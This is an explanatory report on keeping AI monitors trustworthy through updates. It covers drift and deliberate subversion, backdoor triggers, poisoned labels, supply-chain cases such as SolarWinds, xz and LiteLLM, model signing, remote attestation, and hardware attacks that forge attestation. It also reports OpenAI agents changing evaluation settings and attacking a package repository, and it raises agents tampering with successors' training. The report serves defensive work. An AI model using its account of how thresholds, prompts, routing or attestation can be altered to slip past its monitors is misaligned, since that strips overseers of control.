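# How to keep AI monitors trustworthy when they are retrained or updated

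## What is an AI monitor, and what can go wrong when it is updated?

An AI monitor is a model that classifies or grades the inputs, outputs or internal states of another AI system, the monitored model. Developers use monitors because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not reliable enough on its own, and because people cannot read every conversation or approve every command a coding agent proposes. A monitor's verdict often takes effect immediately, by blocking an answer, allowing a command to run or sending a case to a human reviewer.

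Developers also retrain monitors, rewrite their instructions and replace them with newer models. With each change, someone could tamper with the monitor or its standards could shift without anyone noticing. Software engineers have long had tools for checking that a new version of a program is genuine, but it is not obvious that these tools work on trained models, which are a different kind of object from programs.

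### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model is a monitor trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic runs several of them beside Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology guard model, a smaller AI system that fires when a user asks for help with a restricted biology task or when Fable 5 starts to produce a harmful answer. The request then goes to Opus 5, which knows less about biology. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the company makes guard models like this one. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules, and the guard model learns from synthetic examples generated from those rules. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's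 category for warfare agents and their precursors. Nobody can read the rules in the finished guard model, because they are present only as an influence on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks outputs against written criteria. The criteria are in its prompt, the text it receives with each case, so a general-purpose model can do the job without special training. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs permission to act outside it. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a judge called Auto-review grant or deny that permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and took into account the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.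 In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its answer. Guard models and judges mostly work as what *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls text monitors: a second language model reads what goes into and comes out of the first. A probe reuses computation that the monitored model has already done, which makes it very cheap. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google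 DeepMind that informed the probes now running in the public version of Gemini, where they look for attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. In its simplest form a probe flags a prompt of *n* tokens when

σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b ) > τ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The threshold τ is set in a separate step. Kramár and colleagues chose it to minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. These weights reflect a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters, and changing them would change the threshold and therefore the verdicts of the same trained probe.

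### What counts as an update

Kramár and colleagues define a prompted monitor as a prompt paired with a language model. Other kinds of monitor can also be defined by their parts. A monitor's verdict depends on its weights, its threshold, its prompt if it has one, and, for a probe, the model whose activations it reads. A change to any of these is an update, even if no one announces it.

The most thorough kind of update is retraining on new data. For the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the constitution over several weeks and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. Fine-tuning is a lighter update in which the developer continues training from the current weights on a smaller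 set of new examples.

A developer may also move the monitor to a new base model, the general language model it is fine-tuned from. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of Anthropic's classifiers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a later one from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This keeps the flag rate the same, but the two classifiers may still flag different conversations.

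Editing a monitor's prompt takes minutes and does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* points to the judge's policy, a text file in a public code repository. A company can replace one section of it, and an individual user can set a local version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable judge, whose prompt is a fixed template with three slots for the customer's own rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates how much a few words can matter. The judge makes two passes, using the same prompt except for the final instruction. The first pass must answer yes or no immediately and lean towards blocking. The second runs only on actions the first flagged, and reasons before answering. Adding the second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of real traffic, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that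 slipped through from 6.6% to 17% (in a sample of only 52). Much now depends on this judge, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the standard setting for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026.

Compressing a model is also an update. Engineers store its weights with fewer bits each to make it cheaper to run. This rounds each weight slightly and can move a borderline score across the threshold.

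The last kind is easy to overlook because the monitor itself doesn't change. A probe is trained to detect harm from one model's activations, and when that model changes, the patterns the probe relies on may change too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two open models and found that compressing the model seldom hurt the probes, while fine-tuning it caused a large drop in their accuracy in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

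Some updates happen without the user's knowledge. A team that rents its judge from another company may get a new version under the old name. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that a falling score can then mean either that the product got worse or that the judge changed.

### Why monitors change so often

Developers update monitors partly because people keep finding ways around them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and Anthropic promised to refine it further. Developers therefore also update monitors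 to reduce false alarms. Another reason is to reduce computing overhead, which Cunningham and colleagues cut more than fortyfold in one classifier system by adding probes and sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive model.

The August biology update made the classifier more permissive. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced biology-related transfers to the weaker model by about 85%. Because the developer wants such an update to change the classifier's verdicts, its integrity is harder to check than that of a file that should stay the same. Either a real improvement or sabotage could cause such a drop, so the count alone cannot show which one happened. Anthropic's check that harmful content still triggered the classifier is the right sort of evidence, but it can only cover the kinds of content that somebody thought to test.

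### Subversion and drift

An update can go wrong in two ways. Subversion is a deliberate, hidden change that makes a monitor fail in someone's favour. An employee might do it, or an outsider who breaks into the training system. Attackers have corrupted ordinary software through its update channels in much the same way. Drift is an unintended change in a monitor's verdicts between versions or over time.

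Drift can be severe. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IBM's guard model Granite Guardian on 2,000 harmless everyday instructions. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts then fell from 85% to zero. They tested only 20 prompts and scored the replies by keyword, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that it can happen without anyone intending harm.

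Ordinary drift and sabotage also tend to differ in how widely they affect inputs. Ordinary drift comes from a general shift in the weights and flips verdicts wherever the old score was near the threshold, usually in many borderline cases across many topics. A saboteur has reason to keep the damage narrow. The extreme case is a backdoor, where the monitor works normally unless the input contains a particular trigger that activates hidden behaviour.

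This matters for testing. Suppose an update has made the monitor's verdicts wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester who knows the right answers checks *n* inputs at random. The chance of missing the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 1,000 inputs would miss drift that affects 1% of verdicts only about four times in 100,000, but it would miss a backdoor that affects one input in a million 99.9% of the time. A saboteur can also choose a trigger that never appears in normal traffic, and random samples of that traffic would never reveal it.

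Records of how the developer made the monitor can expose a swapped file or an undeclared batch of training data even if every test score looks fine. They don't help against drift, because a monitor can drift just as badly when the developer documents its training fully and honestly.

These are only tendencies. Drift can be uneven, as in Duan's experiments, where probes for private information degraded far more often than probes for refusals. Subversion can also be broad, for instance if someone relaxes the standard for a whole subject. Re-scoring old test items would then reveal the change but not the motive behind it.

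A data vendor might supply human labels for a guard model and also sell its own coding agent. Its annotators, who work fast because they are paid by the item, recognise the layout of their employer's agent, assume its output is fine, and mark it harmless without reading to the end. The guard model then learns to be lenient toward that product. A bribe would have had the same result, but nobody planned this, so it is drift by the definitions above. If a manager at the vendor notices the pattern and decides to keep quiet, it seems right to call it subversion, at least from the next delivery onwards, even though the labels and the weights are the same. Examining the model therefore can't show whether this was drift or subversion. The developer can find and fix the leniency without knowing the motive, but the motive matters a lot in deciding whether to keep buying labels from the vendor.

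### Hashes, signatures and the path from data to weights

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Common hash functions turn a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check that their copies of a model match by comparing a line of characters instead of many gigabytes, though the hash doesn't show whether the model is any good.

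A digital signature links a file to whoever approved it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the file's hash to compute a signature, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that they understood its contents or that the key hadn't been stolen.

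Training sets a model's weights through many small corrections. At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of labelled examples, measures how far its answers are from the labels (the loss, L), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights and η is the step size. Training on 50,000 examples in batches of 32, with three passes over the data, takes about 4,700 steps. Each example affects a great many weights. An engineer can look for the line that causes a behaviour in a conventional program, but a guard model's weights contain no such line. A deliberately falsified label changes the weights through the same process as an honest one.

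### The running example: version 1 and version 2

Suppose a developer has a guard model, version 1, that labels chatbot requests as harmful or harmless. The developer has tested it at length and trusts it. New kinds of misuse have appeared, so engineers fine-tune version 1 on 50,000 new examples and call the result version 2. People at a data vendor labelled 30,000 of the examples, and another model labelled the other 20,000 because human labelling is slow and expensive. Before version 2 goes into service, the developer can ask five separate questions about it.

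1. **Is it the approved file?** Someone may have swapped or edited the weights between approval and deployment. A match rules that out and leaves open whether the approved file was sound.
2. **Did the declared recipe make it?** The engineers say that version 1, these 50,000 examples and this training code produced version 2. An insider could have added 200 examples that appear in no record, then had the result approved and signed in the normal way.
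3. **Did an earlier model corrupt it?** The recipe may be accurate to the last detail and still include 20,000 labels from a model that someone had subverted. Version 1 is an ancestor too, and version 2 starts from its weights.
4. **Does it hide a trigger?** A backdoor could have come in through the vendor's labels, the labelling model or version 1 itself, and the ordinary test scores would look the same with it as without it.
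5. **Does it judge as version 1 did?** The developer wants version 2 to differ on the new kinds of misuse and to agree with version 1 nearly everywhere else. Even with a genuine file, a true recipe, clean ancestors and no trigger, it may have become stricter about medical questions or laxer about fraud, and nobody would have intended either.

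## How have software supply chains been corrupted, and where is a monitor exposed?

A program's supply chain is everything involved in producing it and delivering it to users, including the source code, the people who may change that code, the machines that build the finished program and the service that distributes it. Attackers have broken into these chains at several points, and in each of the three cases below, users received a corrupted file with a genuine signature. The cases differ in which checks would have detected the corruption, which matters to a developer deciding how to check version 2 of the guard model.

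### The build system

SolarWinds sells Orion, a set of tools that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to a company statement reported by Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion. They eventually placed a tool on the server that compiles the programmers' source code into the program customers run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reconstructs how the tool worked. It checked once a second for a build in progress. When it found one, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version, waited for the build to end and put the original back. It compared hashes before the swap, probably so that a mismatched file would not break the build and make the developers suspicious.

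Anyone who read the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished update, and customers' computers accepted the signature because it was valid. A second build from the same source on a clean machine would have exposed the difference, provided that Orion's build was reproducible, meaning that the same source gives everyone the same output bit for bit.

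Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, though according to SecurityWeek only a few hundred interested the attackers enough to receive further malware. In December 2020, about nine months after the first corrupted updates went out, the security company FireEye, itself a customer, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. SC Media reported that SolarWinds later acknowledged two earlier customer support inquiries that seemed, in hindsight, related to the attack.

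### A trusted maintainer

Most Linux systems include xz-utils, a set of compression tools. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, became a maintainer with the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 published two versions with a backdoor. Freund (2024) showed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the backdoor came in two parts. Most of it was in the public repository, inside compressed files disguised as test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of files that Linux distributions download and build from.

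The signature did not prevent this attack either. Liguori (2024), replying on the same mailing list, concluded that the attacker clearly had the signing key and advised against trusting even the project's older archives. Code review didn't help, because Jia Tan was one of the people responsible for it. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but such archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference was not suspicious in itself. Reproducible builds would have helped only if they started from the repository, because everyone who built from the archive would have got the same backdoored program.

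Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by accident. Failed remote logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool was reporting odd errors. By then, most of the affected Linux distributions had included the new versions only in pre-release editions. A corrupted monitor might not show similar signs of tampering. A guard model of a given size does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are, so a backdoor in the weights wouldn't slow it down.

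### The release pipeline

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to language models from many companies. In May 2026 its staff accidentally put a file containing a secret key into a public repository. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that the staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter a platform where the company ran AI coding agents, and found an access token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. From there, the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens and pointed the release pipeline at a malicious repository, then used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it.

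Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, although Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. On 21 October, as LiteLLM put it, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, which passed both the signature check and the two-person approval.

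In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the hash of every file in the source release with the public repository on the day of the attack. The release had an extra line in a build setting that pulled in a folder of malware, and no public commit contained either the line or the folder. Four other files also differed, but only by a harmless edit that earlier, legitimate releases shared, so someone had to judge which differences mattered. LiteLLM's staff noticed the attack within 80 minutes, and the release was available on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, for about an hour and three quarters.

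Attackers had already corrupted LiteLLM once that year, by a different route. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the newest version of a security scanner called Trivy without checking the file's hash. In March someone published a malicious version of Trivy, which exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. The attackers then uploaded their own releases directly to PyPI, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM afterwards adopted a publishing method with short-lived tokens and signed evidence of origin. PyPI points out that this lets users detect a release that did not come through the usual workflow. Users could not have detected the October release this way, because it came through that workflow.

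### Provenance records and public logs

Software engineers' main response to such attacks is provenance, a signed record of which data, code and steps produced an artifact. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how hard this record is to forge. At build level 1 the record exists, but whoever built the software could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's build steps, so an engineer on the project can't easily forge a record.

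A second framework, in-toto, covers the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and the keys allowed to sign for each. Whoever carries out a step signs a list of the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. A verifier then checks that the steps join up. If step *i* passes a file *f* to step *i* + 1, the two lists must satisfy

H(*f* leaving step *i*) = H(*f* entering step *i* + 1)

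where H is the hash function. Anyone who alters the file between the two steps breaks the equality.

The SolarWinds attackers would not have broken an in-toto record, because they swapped the source file after the build step had begun and restored it before the step ended. The record could have listed clean source going in and a backdoored program coming out, and hashes alone can't show that the program wasn't built from that source. SLSA's level 3 makes it harder for an intruder's tool to survive from one build to the next, but users must still trust whoever runs the build service. With xz, a rule that releases be built only from the public repository would have left out the line that activated the backdoor, though Jia Tan could have tried to commit that line openly. At LiteLLM, an accurate record of the source would have listed the wrong repository, which would have protected only users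 who had decided in advance which repository to expect.

A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but not quietly change. It records what was signed, when, and by which key or account. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single hash represents the whole list. Proving that an entry belongs to a list of a billion takes about 30 hashes, since log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30. The log protects users only if the operator shows everyone the same list, which outsiders can check by comparing the final hashes, and if someone reads the entries. If a thief signs something with a stolen key, the key's owner can find that signature by checking the log.

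In November 2026 LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys, a method that usually relies on a transparency log. This reduces the risk of key theft, but it would not have stopped the October attacker, who did not need to steal the key because the pipeline signed the malicious release automatically.

Neither these records nor a signature shows what a file does. In all three cases, the attackers corrupted the file before anyone signed it, so the signature covered the backdoor too and protected it from later alteration.

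### The same entry points in a monitor

Version 2 of the guard model has its own supply chain. Several of its parts are large collections of data or numbers that nobody can review line by line.

| Part | How someone could corrupt version 2 | Closest software case |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Tamper with version 1, whose weights version 2 starts from | The malicious Trivy update |
| Training data | Add examples that no record mentions | The undeclared folder in LiteLLM's release |
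| Labels | Bribe annotators or corrupt the labelling model | The trusted maintainer of xz |
| Training code | Change how the code uses some examples | The swapped source file at SolarWinds |
| Checkpoint store | Replace the saved weights after approval | LiteLLM's redirected pipeline |
| Compiler | Alter the tools that turn training code into machine instructions | The SolarWinds build server |
| Prompt and threshold | Edit a few words or one number | The extra line in LiteLLM's build setting |
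| Test set | Remove the cases that version 2 gets wrong | The disguised test files in xz |

The checkpoint store, the prompt and the threshold are the easiest to protect with ordinary tools, because each has an approved version that should stay unchanged until the next update. But a developer who signs only the weights leaves the prompt and threshold open to tampering, and a guard model with a threshold of 1 would never flag anything, even with perfect weights.

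The store also holds version 1, which the developer would want back if version 2 were corrupt. Liguori's warning about old xz archives applies here, because someone who can replace the newest file may be able to replace the older ones too. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed the hashes of earlier releases that the company had audited. PyPI has closed a similar gap by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in July 2026. A monitor's developer could similarly keep version 1's hash where the people and programs with access to the store cannot change it.

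Training code and compilers are ordinary software, so the SolarWinds case carries over directly. (A corrupted compiler can also pass its corruption on to the programs it compiles, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984.)

The comparison with software supply chains fits labels least well. In xz and LiteLLM, checking the release against the official source would have exposed the attack. A false label from the data vendor is part of the official source, so even an accurate provenance record would not flag it. To find it, someone has to label the example again. Suppose 200 of the vendor's 30,000 labels are deliberately false, and the developer has a random sample of 1,000 relabelled. The sample will contain about seven of the false labels. If honest annotators disagree 5% of the time, it will also contain about 50 ordinary disagreements, give or take seven, so the total would not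 look unusual. The developer would have a better chance of finding the false labels by looking for a pattern, such as disagreements that all concern one product.

It is unclear how many false examples an attacker would need. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents were in pre-training data, the text a general model first learns from, so the figure may not carry over to fine-tuning a guard model. But it suggests that the 200 undeclared examples in the running case are not clearly too few to matter.

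### Who might corrupt a monitor

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on AI models into two kinds. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, while subversion embeds behaviour that makes the model serve the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect through performance tests. The division works less well for monitors. A guard model that gets slightly worse at recognising one type of fraud already serves the fraudster, and such a narrow loss barely changes an average score. If someone deliberately caused the loss and hid it, this is subversion in the sense defined earlier, even though the model has no hidden goal.

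Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, since states have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. Insiders come next, because engineers have direct access to data and weights, and executives can override security controls and explain it as a business need. They think terrorist groups might also try, with less chance of success. They leave out ordinary criminals because they think corrupting a model earns less than stealing it or holding data to ransom. That seems too hasty for monitors, since someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud gains directly from a weaker monitor. LiteLLM's attacker mostly searched for tokens that give access to commercial AI models, but had enough control over the company's releases to do much more.

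Banerjee and Aarne worry most about poisoned training data. They argue that crude changes to the weights are easier to notice, because developers can compare a model with saved checkpoints and their test results. Their exception is a model swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend using checksums, or hashes, to guard against this. The developer signs each checkpoint and regularly compares the hash of the model in service with the approved one. This would answer only the first of the five questions about version 2. It also doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

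They also want several people to authorise each deployment. LiteLLM had such a rule, but one attacker satisfied it with two stolen tokens. The rule protects a monitor only if the developer can tell that the two accounts belong to different people.

The filters that remove poisoned examples from training data need protection as well, and many of these filters are monitors themselves. An attacker who corrupts a filter can then get poisoned data through to the next model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filter catches them. This should reveal a filter that someone has broadly weakened, but a filter with one narrow blind spot could still catch every planted sample.

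Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents as attackers. An agent with unintended goals might tamper with its successor's training, though they judged that current models probably lacked the ability. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 five AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. This fell short of corrupting a successor, but a monitor's threshold and test set are similar settings. Willison also pointed to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the public repository for Ruby packages.

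A developer who lets agents work on a monitor's training or release should therefore give them no more access than it would give a new employee. LiteLLM built its agent platform as an experiment to let agents propose code changes, but the platform held a token with control over every repository. An agent that read the token could have done everything the October attacker did with it. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, and so would an approval step that requires a person to touch a physical device, as long as no token could be used to turn that step off.

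## Is the monitor that is running the one that was approved?

A developer who has approved version 2 of the guard model still needs to know that the servers are running it. Someone could change the model's files in the checkpoint store, on their way to a server, or after a server has loaded them. Model signing lets a server check the files before loading them, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the server loaded.

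### Signing the files

Model signing extends the digital signature from a single file to everything a model needs to run. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a library for it in April 2025 and a standard format in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. The signing program hashes each file in the bundle, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they alter the manifest as well, the signature check fails.

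A developer can sign a model with its own key or use Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. A transparency log records the signature. Whoever verifies the model has to state which identity should have signed it, and verification fails if a different account did. An attacker who has taken over the expected account can still produce a signature that passes.

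*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it, deploys it, or uses it as the starting point for another model. In the running example, the engineers should therefore check version 1's signature before they fine-tune it, and version 2's before release.

According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, NVIDIA's model catalogue was already adopting the standard. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata too. The package page for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* states that the goal is to let users check a model's integrity and provenance without simply trusting whoever trained it. Signing does this for integrity, but it is less effective for provenance because a trainer can sign false claims about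 the training data.

### Remote attestation

An attacker who controls a server can make it skip the signature check and report success. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement about what the server loaded.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard roles. The attester is the machine being checked, here the server that runs the guard model. The verifier, which should be a separate service, checks the attester's evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. It could be the gateway that passes users' requests to the chatbot and blocks those the guard model flags. The verifier needs a list of approved hashes from the developer's release team and a certificate from the chip maker showing that the hardware is genuine.

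A check then runs as follows.

1. The server measures its software, which means hashing each piece before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system, and so on up to the program that loads the guard model, which hashes the model's files. Each layer's hash is on record before that layer runs, so a corrupted layer can't hide its own hash.
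2. The processor holds a private key that no software on the server should be able to read. The chip maker has certified the matching public key.
3. The verifier sends a random number *r* that it has never used before. Without this challenge, an attacker could record an honest report today and replay it tomorrow, after swapping the model.
4. The processor signs the measurement *m* together with *r* and returns the report.
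5. The verifier applies its policy. It accepts the report only if the signature matches a certified key, *r* is the number it has just sent, and *m* is on the approved list. It may also insist on recent firmware.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog that resets a device when fresh attestation results stop arriving. A gateway could similarly hold back the chatbot's answers until the guard model's server passes attestation. A failed check would then cause an outage, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether to accept one or fall back on another monitor.

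A report made at start-up doesn't cover what happens afterwards. *Code Attestation for Monitor Compromise Detection* (Mifsud and Colombo, 2025) addresses this problem for conventional monitors, which are programs that watch other programs for rule violations. An attacker with enough access can alter such a monitor's code in memory, disable its checks or interfere with its reports. In the paper, a Java monitor repeatedly hashes its own loaded code and sends the result, authenticated with a secret key, within a time limit set by the verifier. In simulated attacks, this method detected a change to a single value, missing code, extra code, and replayed or delayed reports. It also raised processor use from about 8% of one core to brief peaks of about 80%.

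To reduce this overhead, they tried hashing a random part of the code each time. If each check covers 5% and an attacker has changed one small piece, the chance of catching it within *k* checks is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, so the verifier needs about 90 checks to reach 99%. For a guard model, this would work better on the weights than on the settings. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the file, so almost any sample would reveal it, but a random sample would usually miss a change to the threshold, which is a single number. The server should therefore hash the prompt and the threshold in full every time, which takes almost no computation.

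Java also changes a program's representation in memory as it runs, so Mifsud and Colombo had to remove this variation before hashing. A guard model's weights stay fixed while it serves requests, so they are easier to measure than ordinary code.

### What the measurement has to cover

Hashing only the weights would miss many ways of disabling a monitor. A better measurement combines the hashes of all its parts:

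m = H( H(weights) ‖ H(tokenizer) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(threshold) ‖ … )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end. A change to any part changes *m*.

| Part | What an unrecorded change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Alter any verdict |
| Tokenizer | Split the text differently, so that the model reads input unlike its training data |
| Prompt | Relax a rule in a few words |
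| Threshold | Let through everything below a new, higher score |
| Monitored model, for a probe | Produce activations that the probe was not trained on |
| Routing | Keep harmful cases from reaching the monitor |
| Alarm handling | Let a request proceed after the monitor has flagged it |

Some prompts, such as the one for Claude Code's judge, vary by customer, so no single hash can cover every finished version. The developer can include the hash of the shared template in the measurement and keep a separate signed record of what each customer entered.

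Routing and alarm handling are harder to verify because they usually run on other machines. Only a small share of Codex's actions reach the Auto-review judge, and someone could bypass it by changing the rule that selects those actions, without changing the judge itself. Anthropic's biology guard model could keep raising correct alarms while an altered gateway failed to act on them. Birkholz and colleagues allow for devices with several parts that each produce their own evidence. A developer could treat the monitor, router and gateway as parts of one such device, and let traffic through only when all three pass.

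Even then, a full queue or a broken network connection could stop an alarm from reaching anyone. Operators can check for this by regularly sending known harmful requests through the whole system and confirming that each one is blocked or reaches a reviewer. A handful a day is enough to test whether the parts are connected.

### What a match establishes

If the hash function is sound, the key is secret and the measurement covers the right parts, then a fresh, valid report shows that the server loaded the approved monitor. This guarantee applies almost unchanged to learned monitors, because a hash function treats trained weights the same way as ordinary code. The main complication is that a server usually runs a compiled version of the model.

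A matching hash doesn't show whether the approved file was good. If version 2 was already corrupt when the developer approved it, attestation would confirm that every server was running the corrupted model. Reviewers can at least read an ordinary program's source code before they sign it, but they have to judge a guard model mostly by tests and records of its training. A matching hash is therefore no better evidence that the model is sound than those tests and records are.

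The developer also needs to keep the approved list up to date. Version 1 still has a valid signature, and an attacker who can defeat it might want it back in service. Once version 2 is live, the verifier should reject version 1 unless the developer has deliberately restored it.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

Guard models usually run on GPUs, often in a data centre that belongs to another company. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks access by other software on the server, including the hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

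NVIDIA has extended this protection to GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. A remote verifier checks reports from the Intel processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. The hypervisor therefore cannot access the weights, prompts or activations.

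The GPU's report doesn't identify the monitor. In the system that *PAL\*M* (2026) describes, an NVIDIA H100 attests to its configuration, such as its firmware and whether confidential mode is on, so software in the protected virtual machine has to hash the model. That virtual machine also has full privileges to configure the GPU, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out, so a developer can't trust the GPU's evidence without also trusting the processor's.

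### Attacks on the hardware's evidence

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken this part of the chain. Several attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module. One of them, Battering RAM, used a device costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work. It worked only with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

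*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, showed an attack that worked on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer and so passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without protection. Someone who attacked a monitor's server this way could show the verifier a report for version 2 that passes every check while running another model.

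Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product is still not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to stop. Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company operating the server. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's discoverers thought that rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians and law enforcement could mount such attacks, as could anyone able to tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

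De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* (September 2026) that an attacker doesn't need to steal the key. Their interposer costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely in software. The interposer makes the processor read old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they used it to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the processor signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that designs like TDX don't guarantee that data is current, so that they can cover the large memory of a cloud server. The Blackwell benchmarking paper, published a month before *DDRop*, had listed replayed memory among the things the hardware detects, which *DDRop* shows is wrong for TDX.

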